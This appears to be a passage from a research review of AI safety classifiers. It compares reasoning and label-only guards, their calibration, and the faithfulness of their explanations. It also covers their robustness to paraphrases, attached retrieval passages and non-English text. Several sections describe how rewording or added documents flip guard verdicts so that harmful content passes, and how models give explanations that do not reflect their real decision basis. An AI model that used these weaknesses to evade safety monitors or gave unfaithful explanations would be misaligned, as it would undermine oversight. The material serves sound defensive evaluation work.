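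Liu and colleagues tested whether explanations help people find labelling errors. Three annotators reviewed test items where GuardReasoner disagreed with the official label, and they could see its verdict and explanation. With the corrected labels, the largest GuardReasoner model's average F1 rose from 84.1 to 91.0, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 63.3 to about 65.7. Some of the official labels were surely wrong, but the annotators reviewed only GuardReasoner's apparent mistakes, so their changes were almost certain to favour it. Fluent explanations may also have swayed them. Liu and colleagues call this a crude test of explainability.

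A readable trace may also misrepresent how the model reached its verdict. Islam and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models gave plausible reasoning that did not reflect the real basis of their answers. *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard that discards teacher traces if they fail to justify their verdicts under the written policy, before the student trains on them. This can't guarantee that the student's own explanations are faithful.

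A classifier that uses latent reasoning produces no reasoning text to read unless the developer adds it back. Sai and colleagues warn that CoLaGuard may inherit biases from its training traces, and that these are harder to notice than in a model that writes its reasoning. *LPG* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps two stages of reasoning latent and the last stage in ordinary text. RealGuard uses a separate small model to write explanations on request, and a language model judged up to 88% of them acceptable.

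LR-GUARD can rebuild all three parts of its reasoning after the verdict. One annotator compared 100 rebuilt traces with the teacher's originals and found that 72 preserved the meaning of every part. The rebuilt comparison agreed with LR-GUARD's verdict in 85 of the 100 traces. In the other 15, an auditor would have received an explanation that did not support the classifier's decision to block or allow the prompt.

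## Whether the reasoning improves the classifier

The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scores about 14 points higher than Llama Guard 3 on prompts and responses, but the reasoning may not be the cause. Both classifiers start from the same Llama model but learned from different data, by different methods and under different definitions of harm. Comparisons with other safety classifiers involve further differences, such as model size and design.

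A fair test is to train the same model twice on the same examples, once with the reasoning traces and once without. GuardReasoner reports such a test, in which the traces added 6 to 16 points. However, at least one of the label-only models seems to have trained badly, as described above.

### Removing only the reasoning

Na repeated the test in June 2026 with GuardReasoner's own training data. Na trained one copy of Llama 3.2, with 1.24 billion parameters, to write the trace and then the verdict, and another to write only the verdict. Both copies made a single pass over the same data with the same training settings. Na did the same with T5, a smaller model in which an encoder reads the text and a decoder writes the answer.

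Na also trained LeanGuard, the 395-million-parameter encoder described earlier, on the verdicts alone, with a small output layer for each of GuardReasoner's three tasks (detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals). The table gives F1 on 13 public test sets, averaged over the three tasks and three training runs.

| Model | Parameters | Trained with traces | Trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
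| Llama 3.2 (decoder) | 1.24B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 (encoder and decoder) | 220M | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| LeanGuard (encoder) | 395M | not applicable | 82.90 |

For Llama, the difference of 0.07 points is well within the variation between runs, which was up to 0.4. T5 did seven points worse with traces. Na suspects that small errors T5 makes in writing the trace cause it to misclassify, and gives this result little weight.

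For the smallest model, nearly all of GuardReasoner's reported gain seems to come from comparison with a weak label-only model. After training on traces, its developers' model scored 81.0, close to Na's 81.35, but their label-only version scored 74.7, while Na's scored 81.42. The released GuardReasoner, which had more training, including the preference stage, scored 82.05 on Na's tests, only 0.63 points above Na's label-only Llama.

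Na also concludes that reasoning doesn't help at 3 billion parameters, but this has less support because Na did not train a label-only decoder of that size. Na instead compares the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which scored 82.50, with LeanGuard, which scored slightly higher but has a different design and newer pretraining. Na accepts that such comparisons show only that a small classifier without reasoning can be good enough. The Llama experiment also trained only a small set of added weights for one pass over the data, and a model may need longer than that to learn to write good traces.

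In Sreedhar and colleagues' comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model, described above, traces raised average F1 on public benchmarks by 0.009, while repeated runs of one model usually differed by less than 0.005. Together, the two experiments suggest that reasoning adds between zero and one point of F1 on the usual benchmarks. The gain was larger on custom policies, as discussed below.

General models used as classifiers don't clearly benefit either. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports tests of Gemini, Claude and GPT models on detecting attacks in prompts. Every model had a lower F1 with thinking on, although the tests allowed little thinking, such as 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude.

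Reasoning also costs a great deal of computation. Na estimates the cost ratio between a reasoning decoder and an encoder as

cost ratio ≳ (T + 1) × (decoder parameters / encoder parameters)

where T is the number of tokens in the trace. A trace of about 100 tokens makes the ratio more than 300 for the models above, and Na's headline figure is about 100. The formula treats every new token as a fresh reading of the whole text, but real systems reuse earlier computation and process many requests together. Under those conditions, GuardReasoner's developers measured 36 milliseconds per query for their largest model and 14 for its label-only version.

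### Wrong labels

When Na corrupts training labels at random, LeanGuard's F1 falls by 0.81 points for every 10% of labels corrupted, and the label-only T5's falls by 1.55. With 10% of its training labels corrupted, LeanGuard scores 82.16, about the same as the 1.24-billion-parameter GuardReasoner model trained on clean labels.

Na's experiment doesn't show how a reasoning classifier would respond to bad labels, because Na corrupted the labels only for the two label-only models. Na nevertheless offers the result as evidence that a reasoning classifier is no more robust to bad labels. A reasoning classifier might do worse, because its training traces would also contain arguments for the wrong labels.

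### Recall when false alarms must be rare

The comparison changes more when a classifier may flag only 1% of harmless items. LeanGuard then catches 44.8% of harmful items, and the reasoning classifier catches 10.1%. Na used the probability from LeanGuard's output layer and, for the reasoning classifier, the probability of the word "harmful" when the model writes its verdict after the trace. That choice matters because a finished trace usually makes one verdict almost certain.

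Na's comparison also mixes the effect of reasoning with that of architecture. Chegini and colleagues, a team at Apple, had already separated the two in October 2025 by running the same models with reasoning and without it. They studied two tasks:

- Safety classification, with four test sets of prompts and five of responses.
- Hallucination detection, which means deciding whether an answer is faithful to the documents supplied with the question, with six test sets.

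They tested five general models (Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion) and three reasoning models (QwQ, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1). They also tested fine-tuned models. For safety, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on GuardReasoner's data, and for hallucinations, they used two sizes of Lynx, an existing detector.

With reasoning on, the team let the model finish its trace, then added the opening of the verdict line and read the probabilities of the two possible next words. With reasoning off, they added the opening immediately. The table shows selected results as percentages, averaged over the test sets.

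| Model | Task | Accuracy, reasoning on / off | Recall at 1% false positives, on / off | Recall at 5% false positives, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Safety | 80.6 / 76.9 | 13.8 / 40.0 | 46.0 / 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, not fine-tuned | Safety | 77.7 / 80.0 | 29.5 / 31.8 | 55.1 / 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Safety | 81.8 / 80.5 | 24.1 / 36.1 | 57.8 / 62.5 |
| QwQ 32B | Safety | 80.6 / 80.4 | 8.1 / 31.7 | 40.2 / 59.1 |
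| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | Safety | 80.2 / 81.9 | 22.3 / 39.9 | 54.9 / 63.4 |
| Lynx 8B | Hallucination | 83.0 / 71.9 | 35.4 / 46.5 | 60.5 / 59.0 |
| QwQ 32B | Hallucination | 85.8 / 81.4 | 39.2 / 51.8 | 69.1 / 65.6 |

In safety classification, reasoning lowered average recall at a 1% false-positive rate for all nine models. It raised accuracy for seven of them, but by less than a point for three of those. In hallucination detection, the accuracy gains were larger, but recall with reasoning matched recall without it only when the false-positive rate was allowed to rise to 3% to 5%.

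With reasoning on, the fine-tuned Llama reached 80.6% accuracy, barely better than the 80.0% the original model reached without reasoning. Reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 3.7 points, but most of that gain offset a loss from fine-tuning, which had lowered accuracy with reasoning off to 76.9%. The loss probably occurred because the training examples all contained traces, so the model had no practice at answering directly.

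Some individual test sets were exceptions. When QwQ checked answers to questions about COVID-19, it caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning on and 26.6% with it off, with false alarms limited to 1%. It made few false alarms on this set even without the limit, so the limit only slightly reduced the share of hallucinations it caught.

### Why reasoning hurts recall

With reasoning off, many of the fine-tuned Llama's scores were between 0.3 and 0.7. With reasoning on, most were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for texts it misjudged.

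Suppose the model checks 1,000 harmless texts. At the default threshold it flags 153, but the operator can accept only 10, so the operator has to raise the threshold until 143 false alarms disappear. Because the false alarms score near 1, like the harmful texts the model correctly caught, most of the correct catches disappear too.

On XSTest, where many harmless items resemble harmful ones, the model with reasoning caught 97.4% of harmful responses at its default threshold but none when false alarms were limited to 1%. With reasoning off, it caught 78.2% at that limit. These figures are rough because XSTest has only 446 responses, so the 1% limit allows at most four false alarms.

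Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and asked the model for a verdict. In one example, the probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% by the end of the trace. The average probability over all false alarms also rose steadily towards 100%.

Some of that climb follows from the definition of a false alarm, which is a harmless text whose final score is above 0.5, but the definition doesn't require final scores near 1. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that, on tasks designed to mislead, longer reasoning can raise a small model's confidence without a matching rise in correct answers.

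Reasoning adds to the overconfidence that some classifiers already show without it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, which gives its verdict directly, was among the most accurate guards tested but made many errors with more than 90% confidence.

An operator could try to get a better score out of a reasoning classifier. These are the main options:

- **Ask the model how confident it is.** This works poorly. When QwQ stated a confidence from 0 to 100, it caught 15.5% of harmful items at the 1% limit with reasoning on and 10.0% with it off. In the same test, the probability of the verdict word gave 16.8% and 30.6%.
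- **Demand more certainty.** Chegini and colleagues told QwQ to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% sure. On ToxicChat, its recall with reasoning on rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. Across models and test sets, classifiers with reasoning off still did better overall.
- **Average the scores from both modes.** On safety, this beat both modes for three of the five general models at the 1% limit, but by at most about one point. For the other two, it did worse than leaving reasoning off. The operator also pays for the reasoning every time.
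- **Count votes.** The operator has the model reason several times and uses the share of "harmful" verdicts as the score. In tests on models that handle images, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning usually made the probability of the answer a worse guide to whether it was correct. It made agreement between repeated answers a better guide in all 16 comparisons.

Neither Na nor Chegini and colleagues tried vote counting on safety classifiers. It may not help much with a classifier like GuardReasoner. Its repeated verdicts on the same text rarely differ, as discussed below, so most texts would still score 0 or 1.

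### Classifying images as well as text

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, extended the question in July to AI systems that accept images. ResponseGuard, the classifier in this study, has 2 billion parameters and writes no reasoning. It turns the request, the response and any image into one list of numbers, *h*, and compares *h* with learned reference lists, two for safe content and four for harmful content:

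z_c = log( (1 / K_c) × Σ_k exp(cos(h, r_k) / β) )

p = σ(z_harm − z_safe)

Here r_k is a reference list, K_c is the number of references for class *c*, and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The constant β, set to 0.2, controls how much the closest reference dominates. Having several references lets the classifier recognise different kinds of harm.

Na compared ResponseGuard with GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning classifier, and with Eco, a version of GuardReasoner-VL that produces shorter reasoning traces. All three were trained on the same 123,093 examples, but ResponseGuard used only the labels. The table shows their F1 scores.

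| Test | ResponseGuard | GuardReasoner-VL | Eco version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses, text | 79.71 | 78.83 | 79.31 |
| Responses, with images | 71.60 | 71.19 | 72.01 |
| Prompts, text | 77.76 | 78.74 | 78.43 |
| Prompts, harmful images | 65.52 | 70.93 | 66.79 |
| Prompts, images with questions | 82.41 | 86.47 | 85.82 |

On responses and text prompts, the classifiers score within about a point of each other. Na says ResponseGuard outperforms the reasoning classifiers on responses, but its lead over Eco on the overall average is only 0.17 points, too small to mean much. On prompts with images, GuardReasoner-VL leads by about four to five points.

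Na attributes the gap to perception. Both classifiers see images through an encoder that stayed frozen during training, and GuardReasoner-VL gives only about 6% of its attention to the image when it writes its verdict, compared with 47% if attention were spread evenly over the input. A frozen encoder could explain why both classifiers do worse on images than on text, though Na did not test this by unfreezing the encoder. It doesn't explain why the classifier that reasons does better than the one that doesn't. Reasoning might help on images, or GuardReasoner-VL might have a better base model for them, since the two classifiers start from different models.

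ResponseGuard's main advantage is speed. It gives a verdict in 68 milliseconds, while GuardReasoner-VL writes about 238 tokens and takes 10 seconds. ResponseGuard can therefore recheck an answer after every sentence and stop it partway through. In Na's test, it interrupted 95% of harmful answers before they finished, typically after 7% of the text. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, far too many for a real product. With the threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.56, it still interrupted 94.3% of harmful answers, but Na does not report the share of harmless answers interrupted at that setting.

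ResponseGuard's scores are also more useful to an operator. They are spread out, so it can defer uncertain cases, whereas 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores are at 0 or 1. When ResponseGuard defers the half of cases it is least confident about, its error rate on the rest falls from 17.2% to 5.5%.

### Whether the verdict comes first

Na explains these results by arguing that a reasoning classifier decides before it reasons, and that the trace only justifies the decision. Let y₀ be the verdict the model would give from the prompt alone and ŷ the verdict after the trace. Then:

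if P(ŷ = y₀) ≥ 1 − ε, the trace corrects a wrong y₀ in at most a share ε of all cases

The argument holds only if ε is small. Na estimated ε by having the reasoning classifier regenerate its trace several times for each input and taking a majority vote. The verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. For GuardReasoner-VL, new traces changed 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images, and longer traces were no more accurate than short ones.

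This measures whether traces agree with each other, not whether they agree with y₀, the verdict the model gives without reasoning. Take the prompt about the neighbour's barking dog from the previous section. A model might call it harmless without reasoning, then notice in every trace that the owner has not agreed, and call it harmful every time. Rewriting the trace would never change the verdict, even though reasoning had reversed the original one. A direct test would compare each verdict with y₀.

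Chegini and colleagues made that comparison for the Llama 3 model without fine-tuning. It wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless texts with reasoning off. When reasoning was turned on, it cleared 705 of them but wrongly flagged 63 new ones. Its average accuracy on safety still fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, presumably because it also cleared more harmful texts. A model trained on reasoning traces, like GuardReasoner, might behave differently.

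Na also trained a linear probe on the classifier's activations at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the trace. The probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na takes this to mean that the decision was already made near the start. But the probe might instead be detecting something that doesn't change while the model writes, such as the topic of the prompt.

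A probe trained at the verdict can also appear to have found a decision when it has only picked up the next word, because the activations just before a word must contain what the model needs to write it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe predicted a model's final answer no better than chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but was right 85.7% of the time one token before.

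The best evidence that models decide early comes from outside safety classification. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning models choose whether to call a tool, such as a search engine. A probe on the model's activations could often predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations along the probe's direction, the choice flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The trace then often justified the new choice. This is stronger evidence than the probe's predictions alone because it shows that changing the activations can change the choice.

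Models seem to settle on an answer earlier when the question is easier. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) measures how much of a trace a model writes after its answer can already be detected inside the model. On a scale where 0 means none, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, and 0.012 on a set of much harder science questions. If safety benchmarks resemble the easier test, Na's findings would reflect the benchmarks as much as the classifiers.

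### When reasoning might be worth its cost

Na suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy. A single direction in LeanGuard's activations separates harmful from harmless texts with an area under the ROC curve of 0.926, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. LeanGuard also matches or comes close to the smallest GuardReasoner with only a quarter of the training data, or with only the first 512 tokens of each text. Benchmarks this easy would leave little room for reasoning to improve scores, so they couldn't show whether it helps on harder cases.

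Reasoning is most likely to help with policies that have several conditions. Na expects this too, and Sreedhar and colleagues' results support it, with traces adding about three points on custom policies. Two of the hallucination tests also support it. Reasoning raised QwQ's accuracy from 54.7% to 80.4% on the test that requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, and from 60.2% to 89.5% on the test that uses financial documents.

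*LPG* tests whether a classifier applies the policy it receives. For texts that broke a rule, the test deletes that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict becomes "safe". Qwen3, a general model with 4 billion parameters, changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases without reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard, a specialised guard model, did so in 36%.

That last result weakens a finding that seems to favour leaving reasoning off. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports that the guard's F1 on user-written rules differs by only 1.3% between its reasoning and fast modes. If DynaGuard often ignores which rules are in force, the two modes could score similarly even if applying the rules correctly requires reasoning.

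*AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard that learns to decide for each policy whether to write out its reasoning. It reasoned on about a third of the policies and matched the F1 of a version that always reasoned. Without a training reward for reasoning only where it helped, the guard was reasoning on nearly every policy after about 60 training steps.

Training on traces may help even if the classifier never writes them. Na did not test this, because the label-only models never trained on traces. Sreedhar and colleagues did, and with reasoning off, their classifier trained on half traces and half labels slightly beat the label-only one on public benchmarks. The latent-reasoning classifiers described above are another attempt to keep this benefit without the delay of writing traces. With reasoning off, training on traces raised the recall of Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama at the 1% limit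 from 31.8% to 40.0% but lowered its accuracy by three points. They did not train that model on labels alone for comparison, so the gain in recall may come from the labels rather than the traces.

The decision also depends on how much labelled data a developer has. OpenAI's guard gpt-oss-safeguard reasons directly from a written policy, but classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, according to the *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends the reasoning guard for developers who lack those examples, face subtle kinds of harm, or care more about explained verdicts than speed.

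Auditors may want those explanations even if they don't improve accuracy. Na agrees, but suggests generating them only when someone asks. DynaGuard's fast mode can similarly write an explanation after its verdict. That explanation can't have influenced the verdict, so auditors should treat it as a suggestion to check against the policy. They should treat a trace written before the verdict the same way, because it may not reflect how the model decided, as discussed above.

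## Harmless lookalikes, reworded requests and unfamiliar contexts

A classifier can do well on an easy benchmark by relying on surface cues, such as alarming words or a familiar style of writing. Researchers test for this by giving the classifier harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and by rewording a text without changing its meaning, placing other documents beside it, or translating it.

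### Harmless requests that look harmful

"How do I kill a frozen program?" contains a violent verb but is harmless. The benchmark XSTest has 250 harmless prompts of this sort, plus 200 harmful ones for contrast. OR-Bench also tests for mistaken refusals, and its hard subset contains 1,319 harmless prompts. On XSTest, a single prompt changes the false-positive rate by 0.4 percentage points, so small differences between classifiers mean little.

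A good result on lookalikes doesn't guarantee few false alarms elsewhere. In a lookalike test by Islam and colleagues, the version of LR-GUARD trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged only 4% of the harmless prompts, but it wrongly flagged 40% of those in Aegis 2.0. Alarming words probably don't explain most of the Aegis errors. WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 may use different standards for what counts as harmful.

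*HaloGuard 1.0* treats false alarms near the edge of a policy and false alarms on everyday text as separate problems that need separate training data. About 48% of its 1.26 million examples are harmless prompts close to a forbidden category, including paired hard negatives, and another 17% are ordinary harmless prompts. Across seven benchmarks, the 0.8-billion-parameter model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. These averages don't isolate the effect of either kind of harmless data. The paper also uses XSTest prompts as raw material for training, so XSTest would not be a fair test of this model.

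Sharma and colleagues isolated the effect of harmless data using the chemical-weapons constitution. They trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from the list of permitted categories, keeping the contractors' pool of harmless text in both cases. Including these examples improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by over 40%.

This experiment measured attacks blocked, not refusals, but both depend on the classifier's threshold. A classifier that has seen little harmless chemistry may give a high score to a question about reaction rates. The operator must then either accept extra refusals or raise the threshold and miss more attacks.

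The team also removed parts of the permitted list one at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry, which the classifiers should ignore. Each removal hurt performance, especially for the output classifier, and no single part mattered most for both. In preliminary experiments, the team reduced false alarms by expanding the permitted list to include categories that an earlier version had wrongly blocked and retraining.

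The classifiers still had difficulty with advanced chemistry. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, so a small classifier may know too little chemistry.

Real users would also notice more refusals when discussing chemistry. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the main model refused on its own. On Anthropic's ordinary traffic, the classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, about a ninth as much.

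### Reworded text

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested whether a guard's verdict on a response changes when the response is reworded. Guard scores run from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. One guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41.

The experiment started from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset. A 4-billion-parameter language model paraphrased each response, then discarded the paraphrases it judged to have a different meaning. A response counts as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets the opposite verdict. The table shows the percentage of responses that flipped, grouped by the original's score: clearly unsafe (0.25 or less), ambiguous, and clearly safe (0.75 or more). The averages weight the three groups equally.

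| Guard | Clearly unsafe | Ambiguous | Clearly safe | Average | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.3 | 44.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.8 | 50.9 | 18.2 |
| Granite Guardian 8B (IBM) | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.1 | 27.9 | 9.1 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.8 | 28.4 | 15.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.6 | 29.8 | 15.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.5 | 35.0 | 6.5 |

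Verdicts on clearly safe responses almost never flipped. Flips on clearly unsafe responses are more worrying, because they mean rewording can get a harmful response past a guard that had confidently flagged it.

These rates probably overstate the problem. Values such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses were in the clearly unsafe group. The rates also rise with the number of paraphrases, because a response counts if even one paraphrase flips the label. Some paraphrases changed the meaning. When Pinneri and Louizos tested their filtering model on a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had nearly the same meaning. Precision passed 90% only when they kept its most confident judgements, which covered 6.5% of the true paraphrases. In one of their examples, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back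 to their own country", and Llama Guard 3's score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The second sentence is more hostile, so a lower score is reasonable.

Their remedy needs no human labels. The guard scores every paraphrase in a set, the method picks one target score p̂ for the whole set, and training pulls each score p_i towards it:

loss = (1/n) · Σ |p_i − p̂|

The choice of target matters most. Pinneri and Louizos first convert the scores to logits, log(p / (1 − p)), and check whether they are skewed to one side:

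- If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile.
- If a few look much less safe than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile.
- If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, slightly on the cautious side.

Suppose five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90. The last two are outliers towards "safe", so training pushes both down towards a target of 0.12. The mean of all five is 0.37. When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean as the target, flips became rarer partly because scores drifted towards "safe", and accuracy fell.

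With the skew-based target, the average flip rate fell by about 58% in relative terms. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a public set of labelled responses, rose for five of the six guards. The average gain was about 2.5% in relative terms, or 1.6 percentage points. The method rewards agreement, though, so if a guard misjudges most paraphrases of a response, training will teach it to misjudge them all.

Results were mixed on styles the guards had not seen in training, including legal jargon and pirate talk. Flips became rarer on clearly unsafe responses for all six guards, but more common on clearly safe responses for three of them. The study reworded only responses, so it doesn't show how often rewording a user's request changes the verdict.

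### Documents placed beside the text

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the user's question before the main model answers. A safety classifier may then receive the passages too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful queries, with and without five Wikipedia passages attached. The guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which the team instructed to act as classifiers. The team also had eight language models answer the queries and ran the guards on about 54,000 of the answers.

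The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes when the passages are present:

flip rate = number of changed verdicts / number of items

On queries, the flip rate ranged from 3% for gpt-oss-120b to 24% for Llama Guard 4 and averaged 10.9%. About 72% of these flips replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one, and the share of harmful queries that the guards missed rose by about 7 percentage points. On responses, the flip rate averaged 8.4%, and 64% of the 150 flips checked by hand made the verdict wrong.

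A guard's stability on queries poorly predicted its stability on responses. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable guard on queries but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on responses. In contrast, gpt-oss-20b was the second most stable guard on queries but the least stable on responses, where 15% of its verdicts flipped.

A single passage caused most of the flips, and increasing the number to as many as ten changed the flip rate only slightly. For some guards, though, more passages made the flips more often wrong. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips on queries were wrong, compared with 95% with ten. Randomly chosen passages also caused flips, though usually somewhat fewer than relevant ones.

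She and her colleagues repeated the test with the harmless prompts from XSTest and the hard subset of OR-Bench. About 14% of verdicts changed, but only a third of the new verdicts were wrong, and false alarms became rarer overall. Encyclopedia text seems to push verdicts towards "safe", much as a higher threshold would.

Raising the reasoning effort from low to high helped gpt-oss-120b a little, lowering its flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on responses. With the same change, gpt-oss-20b ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict about 20% of the time. Telling the guards to ignore the passages lowered the flip rate for all five guards on responses and for three on queries, but for four of the five it raised the share of query flips that were wrong.

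She et al. did not try the obvious remedy of training a guard on queries with passages attached. Their smallest guard has 8 billion parameters, so smaller students could be more or less stable. An operator can avoid part of the problem by running the input classifier on the user's question before the system adds any passages, but that leaves the passages unchecked.

Long texts are also difficult, because developers train most guards on short ones. *LongGuard* (2026) introduces a benchmark that places a harmful passage inside a longer text of up to 32,000 tokens, and describes a fix that restored detection on five benchmarks without retraining. The HaloGuard developers, who trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, split long texts into overlapping windows and flag the whole text if any window looks unsafe. A text of 10,000 tokens takes about four windows of 4,096 tokens. Splitting stops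 harmless text elsewhere from diluting a harmful passage, but each added window raises the chance of a false alarm. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a text split into four windows would have a 3.9% chance.

### Other languages

Classifiers usually do worse outside English, and the loss varies widely. The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The first four rows come from *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a guard for 17 languages. Different groups of rows use different tests, so only the gap within each row is comparable.

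| Guard | Parameters | Test | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, large | 7B | Aegis, translated | 87.9 | 83.0 |
| PolyGuard, small | 0.5B | Aegis, translated | 84.7 | 72.9 |
| DuoGuard | 0.5B | Aegis, translated | 83.4 | 59.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | Aegis, translated | 67.4 | 62.2 |
| CREST, large | 0.56B | Aegis 2.0, 11 languages absent from training | 85.2 | 81.3 |
| ConsistentGuard | 3B | ToxicChat, Bengali | 84.3 | 73.6 |
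| GuardReasoner | 3B | ToxicChat, Bengali | 84.2 | 73.9 |

The smaller PolyGuard model lost 11.8 points on translated text, and the larger one lost 4.9. Both were trained on the same 1.91 million examples, so size probably explains much of the difference.

Training on translated data recovers much of the loss. In *CultureGuard* (2025), an English-only guard averaged 64.2 across languages, while a guard with the same base model but multilingual training data averaged 81.7.

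Developers may not need safety data in every language. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) started with an encoder pretrained on unlabelled text in 100 languages. They sorted the languages into eight clusters by how similarly the encoder represents them, then trained on one English safety dataset translated into 12 other languages, with one or two languages per cluster. The larger model averaged 86.3 in English over six test sets and about 84.7 in 11 languages that have little text available for training and were absent from its safety training. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 on Assamese, compared with 84.7 for a model trained on Assamese. On Sindhi, the Hindi model did slightly better than the one trained on Sindhi.

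These averages overstate the classifier's performance because several of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts, so flagging too much doesn't lower the score. On Aegis 2.0, which also has harmless items, the score was about 4 points lower than in English. On a multilingual version of XSTest, the larger model scored 69.8. Flagging every prompt in the original XSTest would score 61.5, so this model still largely fails to distinguish harmless lookalikes from harmful prompts in many languages.

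Like the training data, the non-English versions of the six test sets are machine translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which people collected within particular cultures, the larger model scored 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4. Bansal and Mishra take these weaker results as a sign of what translated data misses.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether real conversations fill that gap. They trained the small PolyGuard on translated examples, on real multilingual conversations, and on both:

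| Training data | Translated test (F1) | Other multilingual tests (F1) | Other safety and toxicity tests (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 82.2 | 70.0 | 74.8 |
| Real conversations only | 59.4 | 65.1 | 72.2 |
| Both | 80.1 | 70.4 | 78.8 |

Adding real conversations raised recall on the last group by 4 points, lowered the score on the translated test by 2 points and had little effect on the other multilingual tests. Each score comes from a single run. Removing poor translations from the training data helped one of the two larger PolyGuard models and hurt the other, so translation quality may matter less than expected.

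Translating only harmful prompts can teach a classifier to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. The HaloGuard developers did this at first, and their classifier gave a near-certain unsafe score to the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". They then translated each harmful prompt together with its harmless counterpart into 46 languages. Harmless translations grew to about two thirds of the data and the classifier caught less harm in English, so the developers capped the number of examples per language.

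Distilled reasoning has not closed the gap either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, built ConsistentGuard from 1,000 English examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek V3, a much larger model. After reinforcement learning, they translated the examples into five languages and looked for cases where the model reasoned correctly in one language but not in another. They then trained the model to prefer the correct reasoning in both languages, and penalised it for changing its behaviour on cases it already got right.

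This last stage raised F1 in Bengali and Hindi by 0.1 to 1.3 points, but Bengali stayed 7 to 11 points behind English. Chen and colleagues also found that reasoning can widen the gap between languages. They suggest that their alignment method needs more parallel translations than they had.

Translated training data is hardest to check in the languages where it is most needed. The HaloGuard developers used a language model to confirm that each translated harmful prompt kept its intent. In a trial on Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. The developers turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba and relied on filters that catch refusals and repetitive text. Those filters would not catch a fluent translation with the wrong meaning.

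## Attacks that were absent from the training data

The tests in the previous section changed the wording, surroundings or language of familiar content, but a deployed classifier also receives attacks and kinds of text that were absent from its training set. Published scores are a poor guide to how well it will handle them, because most come from public benchmarks, which can end up in training data.

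### How benchmarks leak, and how to build a clean test

A developer may train on a benchmark directly, or on a larger collection that contains it. Synthetic data adds a less visible route. A language model that read the benchmark during its own training may reproduce its prompts, or close variants, when a developer asks it for examples. If a share c of the test has leaked, then

measured recall = c × recall on leaked items + (1 − c) × recall on new items

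If 40% of the harmful prompts in a test set leaked into the training data, a classifier that catches all of those and 60% of the rest has a measured recall of 76%.

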